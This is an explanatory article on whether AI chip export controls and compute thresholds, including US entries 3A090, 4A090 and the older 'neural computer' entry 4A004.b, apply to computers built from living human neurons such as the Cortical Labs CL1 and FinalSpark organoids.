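# Do AI chip export controls and compute thresholds cover computers made of living neurons?

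## What is a computer made of living neurons, and why does it raise a question for AI rules?

A biological computer uses living nerve cells as part of its hardware. The cells grow on a chip or plate fitted with electrodes, which stimulate them with small electric pulses and record the pulses they fire in return. Pumps, gas supplies and a heated chamber keep the cells alive, and ordinary digital electronics carry data in and out. The neurons in today's commercial machines are human. Technicians make them from adult cells, such as blood cells, rather than taking them from a brain. They turn the adult cells into stem cells, and the stem cells into neurons.

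Cortical Labs, a company in Melbourne, sells such machines and rents time on them over the internet. FinalSpark, in Switzerland, rents access to a smaller installation. Both are tiny next to the AI industry, but it is unclear whether AI rules cover their machines. Governments that want to limit or track AI development do so largely through computing hardware, and they wrote their rules for digital chips. The rules depend on how fast a chip does arithmetic, or how many arithmetic steps went into training a model. Neurons do no arithmetic in that sense. It is also unclear whether anyone should worry if the rules don't cover biological computers.

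### How the machine works

Making the neurons starts with induced pluripotent stem cells, which are adult cells that a laboratory has reset so that they can become almost any tissue. Chemical signals then steer them towards becoming neurons. *Embodied Neurocomputation* (Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Cortical Labs and the Honda Research Institute Europe, describes the process in detail. The researchers made cortical neurons (from the brain's outer layer) and hippocampal neurons (from a region involved in memory and navigation), and froze them after 30 and 40 days respectively. Later they thawed the cells onto coated chips, with 100,000 of each type on chips that held both, and waited another 60 days before testing them. The result is a neural culture, which is a group of living neurons grown outside a body, in this case as a roughly flat layer.

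The chip underneath is an electrode array (in full, a multielectrode array). In Michael Frazis's interview *Living computers*, Cortical Labs' founder Hon Weng Chong describes the array as a glass plate with 64 electrodes at its centre, although the company markets it as a silicon chip. Schottlender, Volkova and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks* that the array measures 8 square millimetres and that users can work with 60 of the 64 electrodes. When a neuron fires, it produces a brief electrical pulse called a spike, which a nearby electrode can pick up. The plate holds about 200,000 neurons, or about 3,000 for every electrode, and Chong says the machine interacts with only a small portion of the neurons.

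A computer made of living neurons needs software to translate in both directions. An encoder turns data into stimulation, and a decoder turns the neurons' spikes back into data. Zhou and colleagues used a simple game in which a simulated agent searches a six-by-six grid for food by following a smell. A sensor value x indicates where the smell is strongest, with −1 for left, 0 for straight ahead and +1 for right or behind. The encoder scales x linearly to a pulse frequency between a minimum and a maximum. One of the better settings ran from 4 to 40 pulses per second, so the frequency was 4 + 36 × (x + 1)/2, which gives 4 pulses per second for left, 22 for ahead and 40 for right or behind. The input electrodes, in the middle of the array, all delivered the same pulses.

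The decoder counted spikes in three other regions of the array, one each for "forward", "turn left" and "turn right". It compared the counts with the culture's spontaneous firing and moved the agent according to the region whose firing had risen most. If the move reached the food or brought the agent closer to it, the neurons received regular bursts at 100 pulses per second. If not, they received pulses at random electrodes and irregular intervals. This feedback is based on the free energy principle, a theory that neurons tend to settle into activity that makes their input more predictable. Regular stimulation should therefore work as a reward and noise as a push to change. The theory is contested as a full explanation, and Chong points out that it would predict animals that stay in a dark room forever.

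Each step of the loop is y = d(b(e(x))), where e is the encoder, b the neural culture and d the decoder. Zhou and colleagues held e and d fixed during every trial, so any improvement had to come from a change in b, the cells. In a digital AI system, by contrast, an algorithm computes new values for the model's parameters and writes them to memory. Nobody writes values to the neurons' connections, and nobody can read them out.

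Other experiments rely more on digital processing. Schottlender and colleagues, at the Dresden University of Technology, tried to get a culture to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They shrank each image from 28 by 28 pixels to 4 by 4, one pixel per input electrode, and trained a conventional classifier on the culture's responses before switching on the feedback. A student's much-publicised set-up for the video game *Doom* used even more digital processing. As Chong describes it in Frazis's interview, an artificial neural network converted the game's pixels into stimulation, and a digital machine-learning model ran alongside the neurons. A working "biological computer" can therefore include a fair amount of ordinary AI on ordinary processors, and anyone measuring or regulating its computing has to decide which part they mean.

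The electronics are much faster than the tissue. *CL API* (Hogan, Doherty and colleagues, 2026) describes the Cortical Labs software, which lets a short Python program read the electrodes up to 25,000 times a second and start a new stimulation within about a tenth of a millisecond. But a session of 1,000 images in Dresden took around three hours, or about 11 seconds per image, and the culture then rested for three hours.

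### The CL1

Cortical Labs sells the CL1, a box about the size of a shoebox. The company showed it in early March 2025 at the Mobile World Congress in Spain, where it brought 30 units, according to Capital Brief. Chong puts the price at around $35,000. TechRadar's *What a deal! You can now rent human brain cells* gives $300 a week for remote use. Most buyers are research laboratories that already know how to culture cells, and a buyer without a laboratory would have little use for the box, as Stuff (2025) noted at the launch. Remote users don't need a laboratory or cell-culture skills, because they can send code to the neurons from a web browser through Cortical Labs' *Cortical Cloud* service.

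Much of the CL1 is life support. A pump moves nutrient fluid past the cells, a filter keeps large growth proteins in while letting waste out, and the machine mixes oxygen, carbon dioxide and nitrogen to keep the acidity steady, because neurons die if it drifts. The computing hardware is modest by comparison, with a quad-core ARM processor, of the family found in phones, and an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. Cortical Labs' *Introducing the CL1* advertises the unit as self-contained, with no external computer required. But for three of their four groups of cultures, Zhou and colleagues used the CL1 as a small incubator and changed the nutrient fluid by hand every day.

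The company promises that the neurons will live for up to six months. Chong told Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, that the company has kept cells alive for 500 days but that the tubing needs replacing every five to six months. The six-month figure may therefore reflect the life of the tubing as much as that of the cells.

Power use is one of the few things about the CL1 for which there is good data. Zhou and colleagues logged 67 units over two days and found a median draw of 22.7 watts, with 98% of readings between 10.6 and 25.5 watts. That fits the company's usual claim of about 25 watts and is a little below the 30 watts reported in Information Age. It contradicts Chong's remark, in NDTV's *Startup Builds Data Centres Powered By Human Brain Cells, Not Chips*, that a unit uses less power than a handheld calculator, which could perhaps be true of the cells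 alone but not of the machine that keeps them alive.

Reports also give different numbers for the neurons in a CL1, varying by a factor of four. TechRadar gives 800,000, as do Schottlender and colleagues, who used the machine in 2026, while Information Age gives 200,000. Chong, speaking for the company, told Frazis that "we typically grow around 200,000 neurons now". The higher figure probably comes from the company's first paper, on the game *Pong* in 2022, which used closer to 800,000. The laboratory protocol in Zhou and colleagues also gives 200,000 per chip for the mixed cultures. That is the number of cells put onto the chip, and some will die before anyone uses it. The company reduced the number deliberately because smaller cultures are cheaper and easier to reproduce, and Chong says it has been looking for the smallest culture that still works.

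### FinalSpark's organoids

FinalSpark grows its neurons as organoids, small three-dimensional tissues that resemble part of an organ, in this case the brain. According to Scientific American's *These Living Computers Are Made from Human Neurons*, each organoid is half a millimetre wide and sits on eight electrodes, and each processing unit holds four organoids. Users log in remotely, stimulate the organoids and record the response. Users can also release dopamine or serotonin, chemicals that brains use for signalling, as a reward. The rent is $500 a month according to Scientific American, and $1,000 according to National Geographic's *Scientists want to build 'living' computers*.

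The Next Web's *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating* reports that the remote platform has 16 organoids, which would be four units. In their 2025 overview *Brain Organoid Computing*, Talavera and Ulmann say that current brain organoids have up to about 100,000 cells and live for between 100 days and 15 months or more. They also note that there is still no general, reliable way to get data into and out of the tissue. Flat cultures have the same problem. FinalSpark's customers pay for access, so no machine needs to cross a border.

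### What runs and what is still a plan

CL1s fit into standard server racks, and in March 2026 Cortical Labs opened what it calls a "Bio Data Centre" in Melbourne. Information Age reported at the launch that the site contained 120 units, and a month later Euronews (2026) reported that, according to the company, about 120 were running. No independent count exists, but the power measurements, which cover 67 units on the company's cloud service, provide a minimum supported by data. In October 2026, *Living computers forge a 'hive mind' and work together to outsmart AI* (Thompson, 2026) reported that the company had linked 15 units into a single system.

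The second site is in Singapore. On 6 August 2026 the medical school of the National University of Singapore showed guests a working rack of 20 CL1s, which NUS Medicine (2026) calls the first that anyone has operated independently. DayOne, a Singaporean data centre operator, designed and supports the infrastructure around it, and the university grows the cells.

The plan for 1,000 units is for a later stage, at one of DayOne's commercial data centres, and is less settled than some news reports suggest. According to DayOne's announcement, the partners "are exploring" a phased expansion that "could potentially reach" 1,000 units, subject to technical validation and regulatory approvals. Chong had hoped that the larger site would start to take shape around September 2026. When the university presented its rack in August, it still described a large-scale centre as an ambition.

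At 200,000 neurons each, the 140 units in Melbourne and Singapore hold about 28 million neurons, and 1,000 units would hold 200 million. A human brain has around 100 billion, according to Talavera and Ulmann. At the measured median, 1,000 units would draw about 23 kilowatts, while a single high-density rack of AI chips can draw more than 100, according to The Next Web. The same article notes that the partners have published nothing on how much work the neurons do per watt, so the low power draw might just mean that the units have little computing capacity.

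### Why AI rules start from chips

Compute governance means steering AI development by tracking, limiting or setting conditions on the computing it needs. It appeals to governments because computing is easier to control than data and algorithms, which anyone can copy at almost no cost. Advanced AI chips are physical objects that very few companies can make, and a large training run needs thousands of them. Officials can count these chips, ask where they went and block their shipment.

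Digital operations can also be added up. If 1,000 chips each perform a thousand trillion operations a second for a million seconds (just under 12 days), the total is 10^24 operations. A legislator can set a total like this as a training-compute threshold and attach duties to any model whose training exceeded it. Such a threshold is attractive because developers can work out before they start training whether a model will exceed it.

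A biological computer fits this scheme only in part. The machines can be counted like any others, but their neurons can be stored frozen, and a laboratory with the right stem cells can grow more without a chip factory. Zhou and colleagues froze theirs at three million per millilitre, so one millilitre would in theory be enough for 15 chips. They also argue that neurons' computation cannot be measured in floating-point operations, because the cells perform none and nobody yet knows precisely how they process information.

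The main legal tool for withholding chips is the control list, a government's list of goods, software and technology whose export may need a licence. An entry applies to any product that meets its technical description, whatever the seller calls it. Each entry on the US list has an Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN. Entry 3A090 covers advanced AI chips; the 3 stands for electronics and the A for physical equipment and components. Entry 4A004 is much older and belongs to category 4, computers. The items it covers include "neural computers", a term that may matter for machines made of living neurons.

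Goods that fall under US export jurisdiction but match no entry on the US control list get the label EAR99, after the Export Administration Regulations. Exporters can send them to most places without a licence, unless the buyer, the use or the destination is restricted. The classification can therefore decide whether a company like Cortical Labs needs government permission for a sale. Australian and Swiss controls also matter, because one of the two companies is Australian and the other Swiss. Both countries' lists share many entries with the American one because governments negotiate them together in a forum called the Wassenaar Arrangement.

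This leaves two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether a biological computer, or any separate part of it, meets every condition in the text of a given rule. The drafters' intent may help clarify an ambiguous phrase, but it cannot extend the rule to a machine that the text leaves out. The second is whether, when a rule does leave these machines out, someone could use neurons to do what the rule restricts with chips, at a scale that matters.

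Early signs suggest that computers made of living neurons won't compete with conventional chips soon. Bloomberg's *Human Brain Cells Run New Data Centers in Singapore, Melbourne* (2026) described the technology as "years or decades away" from challenging mainstream computing, and Chong told Information Age that it is "not meant to replace traditional silicon". But whether the rules cover these computers depends on how the rules are worded. An older export-control entry could well cover a harmless machine and leave a university laboratory waiting for a licence, while a newer rule could miss the same machine without any harm resulting for years.

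## What do the AI chip export controls measure, and would a biological computer meet the test?

The US controls on AI chips measure how much digital arithmetic a chip can do in a second and, for less powerful chips, how much of that capacity fits into each square millimetre of silicon. Neither measure applies to neurons, so a biological computer would come under these controls only if it also contained a powerful conventional chip. The machines on sale today almost certainly don't contain one.

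However, two notes in the controls could each seem to cover living tissue. A note to the chip entry mentions "neural processors", and a note to the matching entry for whole computers mentions analog machines.

### Entry 3A090

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs most export controls, sets the limits for advanced chips in entry 3A090 of its control list. The entry covers "integrated circuits having one or more digital processing units" whose performance reaches certain levels, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. A rule of November 2026 changed which exports need a licence. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) lists four changes, none of which concerns the performance levels.

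The main measure is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate computations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C). Most of the computation in an artificial neural network is this step, repeated. The formula multiplies by 2 because chip makers count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations on their data sheets. Multiplying by the bit length puts chips that use different number formats on one scale, so 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both give a TPP of 4,800.

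The second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the "applicable die area" in square millimetres. A die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. Only logic dies with non-planar transistors, which rise above the surface instead of lying flat as in older designs, count towards this area.

| Paragraph of 3A090 | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| a.1 | 4,800 or more | any |
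| a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| b.1 | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

A chip is controlled if it matches any one row. For example, a data-centre chip with a TPP of exactly 1,600 falls under paragraph a, which applies to more destinations, if its die is 270 square millimetres or smaller, because its density is then at least 5.92. It falls under paragraph b if its die is between 270 and 500 square millimetres, and neither paragraph covers it if the die is larger. The density limits make it harder for a manufacturer to get around the TPP limit by selling several small chips in place of a big one.

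Chips with a TPP below 4,800 escape the entry altogether if nobody designed or marketed them for data centres, which mainly helps ordinary graphics cards. From 4,800 upwards the intended use no longer takes a chip out of the entry, although it can make a licence exception available. (Another paragraph, 3A090.c, covers high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to the processor in an AI chip. It has no bearing on neurons.)

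A further note lists examples of covered chips, including graphics processors, "neural processors", in-memory processors and field-programmable logic devices. In the chip industry, a neural processor is a digital chip that runs artificial neural networks. In any case, the note gives examples of integrated circuits, so it can't extend the controls to a device that isn't one.

In-memory processors are a harder case because some of them compute with analog signals. Such a chip stores a model's weights as electrical resistances, receives the inputs as voltages, and produces the sum of their products as a current. It normally also has digital circuits for control and for converting signals. The TPP formula adds up "all processing units on the integrated circuit", without the word "digital". On one reading, a single digital unit brings the chip under the entry, and the analog units count towards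 its total. On the other, only the digital units count. The technical notes don't settle the point and contain no separate method for analog computation. The ambiguity matters here because a neural culture on a chip also combines digital electronics with something that computes in another way.

### A worked example: the H100

NVIDIA's H100 is a data-centre chip that AI companies have used widely for training. NVIDIA lists its speed with 8-bit numbers as 3,958 trillion operations a second. That figure assumes sparsity, a technique that speeds up the chip by skipping multiplications by zero, and a footnote in NVIDIA's data sheet gives the speed without sparsity as half as high. The export rule uses the value without sparsity, so the calculation is:

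3,958 ÷ 2 = 1,979 trillion operations a second

TPP = 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

NVIDIA's figure already includes the formula's factor of 2, so it corresponds to 989.5 trillion multiply-accumulates a second. With 16-bit numbers, the H100 is half as fast but each operation counts double, so the TPP is the same. With 64-bit numbers, which scientists use for simulations, it performs 67 trillion operations a second, which gives a TPP of 4,288. The rule uses the highest TPP, which is 15,832 for the H100, more than three times the threshold in paragraph a.1.

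For the performance density one also needs the area of the die, which for the H100 is usually given as 814 square millimetres. The manufacturing process is TSMC's 4N, according to the University of Tübingen's *H100* page for users of its computing cluster. That process makes non-planar transistors, so the whole die counts:

performance density = 15,832 ÷ 814 ≈ 19.4

The density limit in paragraph a.2 is 5.92. The H100's die would have to be larger than 2,674 square millimetres for its density to fall below that, so a small error in the area wouldn't matter. The H100 also meets paragraph a.1 on its TPP, whatever its density.

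All of this takes a few minutes with a data sheet and doesn't require running the chip. The rule uses the highest rate that the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure. That works well for AI chips, whose makers compete on trillions of operations per second, but badly for biological computers, because their makers have no such figure to advertise.

### Entry 4A090 and analog computers

Entry 4A090 covers a computer, or a part of one, if it has integrated circuits "any of which meets or exceeds" the 3A090 limits. A server with one H100 therefore falls under 4A090.a, as does a server with eight. Without this entry, an exporter could easily avoid the control on chips by shipping them inside a server.

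The technical note to 4A090 defines "computers" to include digital computers, analog computers and hybrids, which combine analog and digital parts. This wording comes closer than any other in the AI chip controls to describing a biological computer, in which cells that respond to graded electrical signals work with digital electronics. But 4A090 covers a computer only if it contains an integrated circuit over the limits, so an analog computer without one isn't covered, however powerful it is.

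The word "any" means that the test applies to each chip separately, so the capacities of many small chips aren't added together. Under 4A090, the 1,000 CL1s that Cortical Labs and DayOne have discussed for Singapore would count as 1,000 computers without an over-limit chip. A chip that is exempt from 3A090 because it wasn't made or marketed for data centres also doesn't bring the computer containing it under 4A090.

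### The neurons

3A090 would cover the neurons themselves only if they were an integrated circuit with a digital processing unit that reached one of the TPP limits.

Living neurons are not an integrated circuit in any ordinary sense. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 772*, the glossary of the export regulations, defines one kind of integrated circuit, the film type, as an array of circuit elements and metallic interconnections deposited on an insulating base. Its examples of circuit elements are diodes, transistors, resistors and capacitors. Neurons instead grow their own connections in nutrient fluid.

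The word "digital" is less clear-cut. A neuron either fires a spike or doesn't, so one could argue that it handles information in discrete units, as a digital circuit does. The glossary doesn't define a digital processing unit, but it defines a digital computer as equipment that, among other things, processes data using a modifiable stored sequence of instructions. Under a note to that definition, a physical change in wiring or interconnections doesn't count as a modification. A neural culture has no stored instructions, and it presumably learns by changing its connections, so it fits the definition badly.

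TPP is the strongest obstacle to a biological computer meeting the test. A living neuron could be described as a slow multiply-accumulate unit, since artificial neural networks use multiply-accumulates to imitate, very loosely, how a neuron weighs and adds up the signals it receives. But the formula needs a theoretical peak rate and a bit length for the inputs, and there is no agreed way to assign either to a living cell. Researchers at Cortical Labs reject floating-point operations as a measure of what their cultures do. For a CL1 to reach a TPP of even 1,600, each of its 200,000 neurons would have to count as performing 500 million 8-bit multiply-accumulates a second. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, over some thousands of connections, so that rate is far too high.

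Because the controls rely on brochures, a company that advertised its neurons as equivalent to some number of trillion operations a second would be supplying a figure for the formula. Doing so would be unwise, even though the neurons still wouldn't be an integrated circuit.

### The electrode array and the built-in electronics

The electrode array looks more like a chip. If the CL1's array is a glass plate with metal electrodes, as the company's founder describes it, it might meet the definition of a film-type integrated circuit, which covers thin films of metal on an insulating base. Meeting that definition would make no difference, because a plate that only carries pulses in and out has no processing unit. Some laboratories use silicon arrays with built-in amplifiers and signal converters. These may well contain digital circuits, but they are built to record and stimulate, which doesn't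 require fast multiplication.

The TPP formula counts processing units "on the integrated circuit," which almost certainly means circuitry that is part of the chip. A lawyer could argue that the phrase also covers neurons on a silicon array, since they are literally on the chip. But even a court that accepted this reading would have no multiply-accumulate rate to put into the formula.

3A090 could also affect a future array because of how its chip is made. When a chip factory or packaging company exports an advanced logic chip, one made at the 16/14-nanometre level or finer or with non-planar transistors, the rule presumes that the chip is a data-centre AI chip under paragraph a. The exporter can overcome the presumption, for example with a data sheet from an approved designer or, under certain packaging conditions, by showing that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The November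 2026 rule narrowed these options for some designers, depending on where they or their parent companies are headquartered, as Morrison Foerster explains. A neuron's cell body is thousands of nanometres across, so an electrode array hardly needs such fine manufacturing. But if a company moved the decoder onto an advanced chip directly under the cells, it could face this paperwork even though the chip's TPP would be negligible.

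The CL1's other electronics are a quad-core ARM processor and an FPGA. The FPGA is a field-programmable logic device, a type of chip that 3A090 names, so whether it is covered depends on its TPP. The machine's power use gives a rough idea of how high that could be. The H100 has a TPP of 15,832 and draws a maximum of 700 watts, which is about 23 units of TPP per watt. The median CL1 draws 22.7 watts in total, including life support. If all of that power went into a chip as efficient as the H100, the chip would have a TPP of about 513, less than a third of the lowest limit.

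A low power reading doesn't strictly rule out a fast chip, because the rule uses a chip's theoretical peak and a chip can idle far below its peak. Some chips are also more efficient than the H100. Still, reaching 1,600 at 8 bits takes 200 trillion operations a second, and a company that needs to process signals from 60 electrodes has little reason to pay for that.

If the FPGA did score between 1,600 and 4,800, the outcome could depend on the data-centre condition. That condition applies to the chip, so the FPGA's design and marketing would probably matter more than the name "Bio Data Centre", which Cortical Labs gives its building.

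### An outside accelerator for the encoder and decoder

The part of a biological computer that these controls could cover is a conventional AI accelerator working alongside the neurons. Today's experiments don't seem to need one large enough to be controlled. The encoder in Cortical Labs' food-finding experiment is a single line of arithmetic, and even the *Doom* set-up, which includes an artificial neural network, was a student's project. A more ambitious system could use much larger models to encode the cells' input and decode their output.

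An H100 that runs such models falls under 3A090.a, and its server under 4A090.a, whether or not neurons are connected to them. The classification of the biological unit depends on how the system is built. If the unit is a separate box that exchanges data with the server over a cable, it contains no over-limit chip and stays outside both entries. If a manufacturer builds the H100 into the same cabinet as the cells and sells the result as one product, the whole product is a computer that contains an over-limit chip. The exporter would then have to classify the whole product, including the neurons, under 4A090.a, but removing the H100 would take it out of that entry.

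The heading of 4A090 also mentions "related equipment". Unlike 4A004, it doesn't limit that phrase to "specially designed" equipment, so a cautious exporter might worry that it covers a biological unit shipped with an H100 server. That worry seems exaggerated, because every item 4A090 lists contains an over-limit chip. Entry 4A004 is a more serious concern for computers made of living neurons, because it includes "neural computers" and has no TPP limit.

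### Who needs a licence in late 2026

Whether a product covered by 3A090 or 4A090 needs a licence depends on the destination and the buyer, and the rules on both have changed several times since the start of 2025.

In January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It revised the chip controls and added a control on the weights of certain closed AI models. It would have set up a worldwide licensing system with several tiers of countries. In May 2025, under the Trump administration, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it left the text in the regulations. In August 2026, 3A090 still contained a licence requirement for paragraph a chips to "any destination worldwide", which BIS did not intend to apply.

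This left companies unsure which older requirements still held. BIS confirmed in guidance that one of them, from November 2023, remained in force, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Exporters therefore still needed a licence to supply covered chips and computers to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in Country Group D:5, a group of countries under a US arms embargo that includes China.

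The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) finally removed the worldwide requirement through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule restored the earlier licence requirements for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which cover countries that raise national-security or weapons concerns. It also extended them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk that someone will divert the chips elsewhere. Companies with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent don't need a licence in these five countries if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements.

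The same rule uses TPP in a new way, to measure what a data centre provides to remote customers from China and the other D:5 countries. The threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million, which 758 H100s would exceed. This is the only place where the chip controls add up capacity across machines. But the control covers only advanced chips, the computers that contain them and related items, and neurons have no TPP to add.

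The US has loosened its policy towards China for one class of chips. In December 2025 President Trump announced that the government would allow sales of NVIDIA's H200 and a comparable AMD chip in exchange for a 25% fee. In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for such sales and began reviewing applications case by case. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the new policy applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H100 is under both limits, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 3,350 gigabytes a second.

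The text in the Federal Register (2026) attaches conditions. For example, a company's shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it ships to customers for use in the United States, and the recipient must screen remote users. BIS approved licences for more than 879,000 NVIDIA and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, according to House committee records reported in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The records are labelled "Approved, not shipped", so the figure counts approvals rather than deliveries. Even so, a Chinese company that wants more AI computing can now apply for a chip of the H100's class, so it has less reason to look for an exotic substitute that no chip control covers.

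The November rule requires a licence to export advanced chips to Singapore, where the National University runs its CL1s. The CL1s almost certainly contain no such chip and so need no licence under 3A090 or 4A090. But an exporter would have to apply for one to send the university H100s to run encoders and decoders next to them. An exporter generally would not need a licence to send H100s to Cortical Labs' own site in Melbourne, because Australia is neither one of the five added countries nor in any of the listed groups.

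## Does the older export control on "neural computers" already cover them?

The older control may well cover computers made of living neurons. Entry 4A004.b of the US control list covers "neural computers", and its definition fits a working biological computer better than it fits most AI hardware on sale today. The entry has no performance limit, so it doesn't matter that neurons are slow. It also doesn't require the computer to be digital or electronic.

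The best argument against coverage is that the definition describes devices that "mimic" neurons, while a CL1 contains real ones. On balance the wording favours coverage, but not clearly enough for an exporter to rely on it without asking the authorities. The answer also matters outside the United States, because dozens of governments have the same entry on their lists.

### The text of the entry

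In the eCFR, 4A004 covers systolic array, optical and neural computers. Systolic array computers let the user control the flow of data at the level of single logic gates, and optical computers represent data with light. The technical note defines neural computers as "computational devices" that are "designed or modified to mimic the behavior of" one or more neurons. After an "i.e.", it adds that these devices are distinguished by their "hardware capability to modulate the weights and numbers of the ..." between many computational components "based on previous data".

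The definition of a neural computer describes a machine whose physical connections change with experience. Ordinary AI systems store their weights, the strengths of their connections, as numbers in memory, and their processors can do other arithmetic just as easily, so a server full of AI chips probably isn't a neural computer.

The entry's heading also covers "specially designed" related equipment, electronic assemblies and components, which could include an electrode array or a CL1 without cells.

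Entry 4A004.b has no numerical limit, so a neural computer with a hundred neurons has the same status as one with a billion. Other computer entries do have limits. Entry 4A003 covers digital computers only above 70 weighted teraflops, a measure of peak arithmetic speed, and the entry for quantum computers has minimum numbers of qubits.

### An entry from around 1990

The entry is at least a quarter of a century older than the AI chip controls. The Wassenaar Arrangement, the forum of 42 states that negotiates the shared lists, already included it in the computer chapter of its December 1998 list, with the same three designs in the same order (Wassenaar Arrangement's *Computers*). Wassenaar's lists date from 1996 and took much from CoCom, the committee through which Western governments had restricted sales to the Soviet bloc. The neural computer entry probably came from CoCom too.

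The control was probably aimed at special-purpose machines for artificial neural networks, and it is very unlikely that governments had living cells in mind. Engineers were building a lot of this hardware around 1990. Intel's 1989 ETANN chip, for example, stored its connection strengths on the chip as electric charge. Governments may have worried that such machines would recognise ships, aircraft or sonar signals faster than conventional computers could.

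Governments have since loosened the control on digital computers repeatedly. Wassenaar's limit in 1998 was 2,000 million theoretical operations per second. By about 2001 the US limit was 6,500 million, according to *Category 4*, a copy of that part of the US list. After a change of measure, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2017 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2018) raised the US limit from 16 to 29 weighted teraflops. The bureau's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) raised it to 70, because ordinary database servers were about to pass 29. The control on neural computers had no performance limit to raise, so it stayed as strict as it was in the 1990s.

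Officials have revisited 4A004 in recent years and kept its entry on neural computers, 4A004.b. Wassenaar's members review the lists every year and have removed a lot from the computer chapter. The 1998 version had entries for hybrid computers, fault-tolerant computers, graphics accelerators and "expert systems", and the corresponding US controls no longer include the hardware entries among these. In 2018 the Bureau of Industry and Security moved the definition of neural computers from the general glossary into 4A004. In October 2023 the Bureau's *Implementation of 2022 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions and Request for Comments* (2023) added the words "For the purposes of" to the entry's technical notes. Neither change affected what the entry covers.

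A related control, paragraph 3A001.a.9 in the electronics category, once covered neural network integrated circuits, but the eCFR now lists it as "[Reserved]", meaning the slot is empty. It is unclear when the control was deleted or what the official reason was. The bureau's main Wassenaar rules of 2015, 2018, 2020 and February 2023 all explain changes to 3A001, but none of those explanations mentions a.9. The bureau probably deleted it because neural network chips had become ordinary consumer goods. It often cites "advancement of technology" for such deletions, and most new phones now contain a neural processor.

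The old paragraph wouldn't have covered a neural culture, since a culture isn't an integrated circuit. Its deletion still matters for how to read 4A004.b, but it can support either side. An exporter could argue that governments no longer regard neural hardware as sensitive and forgot to delete 4A004.b. An official could reply that governments removed the control on chips and kept the one on computers, which suggests that they still wanted to control the computers. The official has the better argument, because 4A004.b is still in force whatever the reason for keeping it.

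### Is a culture on electrodes a "computational device"?

The export regulations define digital and hybrid computers but not "computational device". In ordinary English the phrase means a device that takes in data, transforms it and outputs a result. A CL1 does this when it plays the food-finding game described earlier. Cortical Labs also markets the machine as a computer, so the company would find it awkward to tell an export authority otherwise.

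The argument against coverage is that these machines are laboratory instruments, because much of the work people do with neurons on electrodes isn't computing. For example, a laboratory that adds a drug to a culture and records how the firing changes is doing an experiment on tissue. Laboratories used electrode arrays this way for decades before anyone sold a biological computer, and they can use a CL1 the same way.

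For digital computers, such an argument has some support in the regulations. A note to 4A003 gives a digital computer the control status of the equipment it is part of, if the equipment needs it to work and it isn't a "principal element". Entry 4A004 has no such note. The manufacturer of a plain recording system can still say that it never designed a computer, and would probably be right. The argument is much weaker for the CL1, which Cortical Labs designed to run users' code on neurons.

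The technical note also uses the word "computers" to define systolic and optical machines, but "computational devices" to define neural ones. The difference might be accidental. If it matters, the neural definition is slightly wider, although the heading still limits the whole entry to computers and the equipment and parts made for them.

### Can a real neuron "mimic" a neuron?

A device made of neurons wouldn't normally be said to mimic them, just as a real apple wouldn't be said to mimic an apple. If the drafters had wanted to control devices that contain neurons, they could have written "consisting of or mimicking". They knew how to list living things, because category 1 of the same list controls microorganisms. An exporter facing a penalty could also argue that people need fair notice of what a rule forbids, and a court in a criminal case would probably resolve real doubt in the exporter's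 favour.

There are two good replies. One is that the definition applies to the device rather than to the single cell. Engineers built the CL1 so that a collection of neurons on glass would behave in some respects like a collection of neurons in a brain. The reply works even better for FinalSpark's organoids, since an organoid only resembles part of an organ. (It is tempting to add that technicians have "modified" blood cells until they behave like neurons. But the result of that process is a neuron, so this leads back to the original problem.)

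The other reply relies on the "i.e." in the technical note. The words after "i.e." restate the words before it, so they define what mimicking a neuron means in this entry. On this reading, a device mimics neurons if its hardware can change the weights and numbers of its connections based on earlier data, whatever it is made of. This seems the more natural reading, and it avoids the odd result that a crude electronic imitation of a neuron would need a licence while a real neuron, which does the same thing better, would not. Someone who reads the two halves as separate conditions can still answer "no".

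### Do synapses count as hardware that changes with data?

The rest of the definition fits neurons well. Neurons connect through synapses, and neuroscientists have known since the 1990s that electrical activity strengthens or weakens synapses in cultured cells. Neurons also grow new synapses and lose old ones. A culture can therefore change both the weights and the numbers of its connections, as the definition requires. An electronic device with fixed wiring might be able to change only the weights.

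The definition seems to use "hardware" in contrast to software, although this is arguable because the word usually means machinery or electronics. The entry leaves out conventional computers that imitate a changing network by running a program. In a culture of neurons, the connections are physical and change without a program. The export regulations also sort everything they cover into commodities, software and technology, and a living cell can only be a commodity.

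The phrase "based on previous data" requires that earlier input affect the connections. In the food-finding experiments, only the cells could learn. How well cultures learn is disputed, but 4A004.b requires the ability to change connections in response to data, not the ability to learn well or to learn anything useful. It also doesn't matter that nobody can set the connections or read them out.

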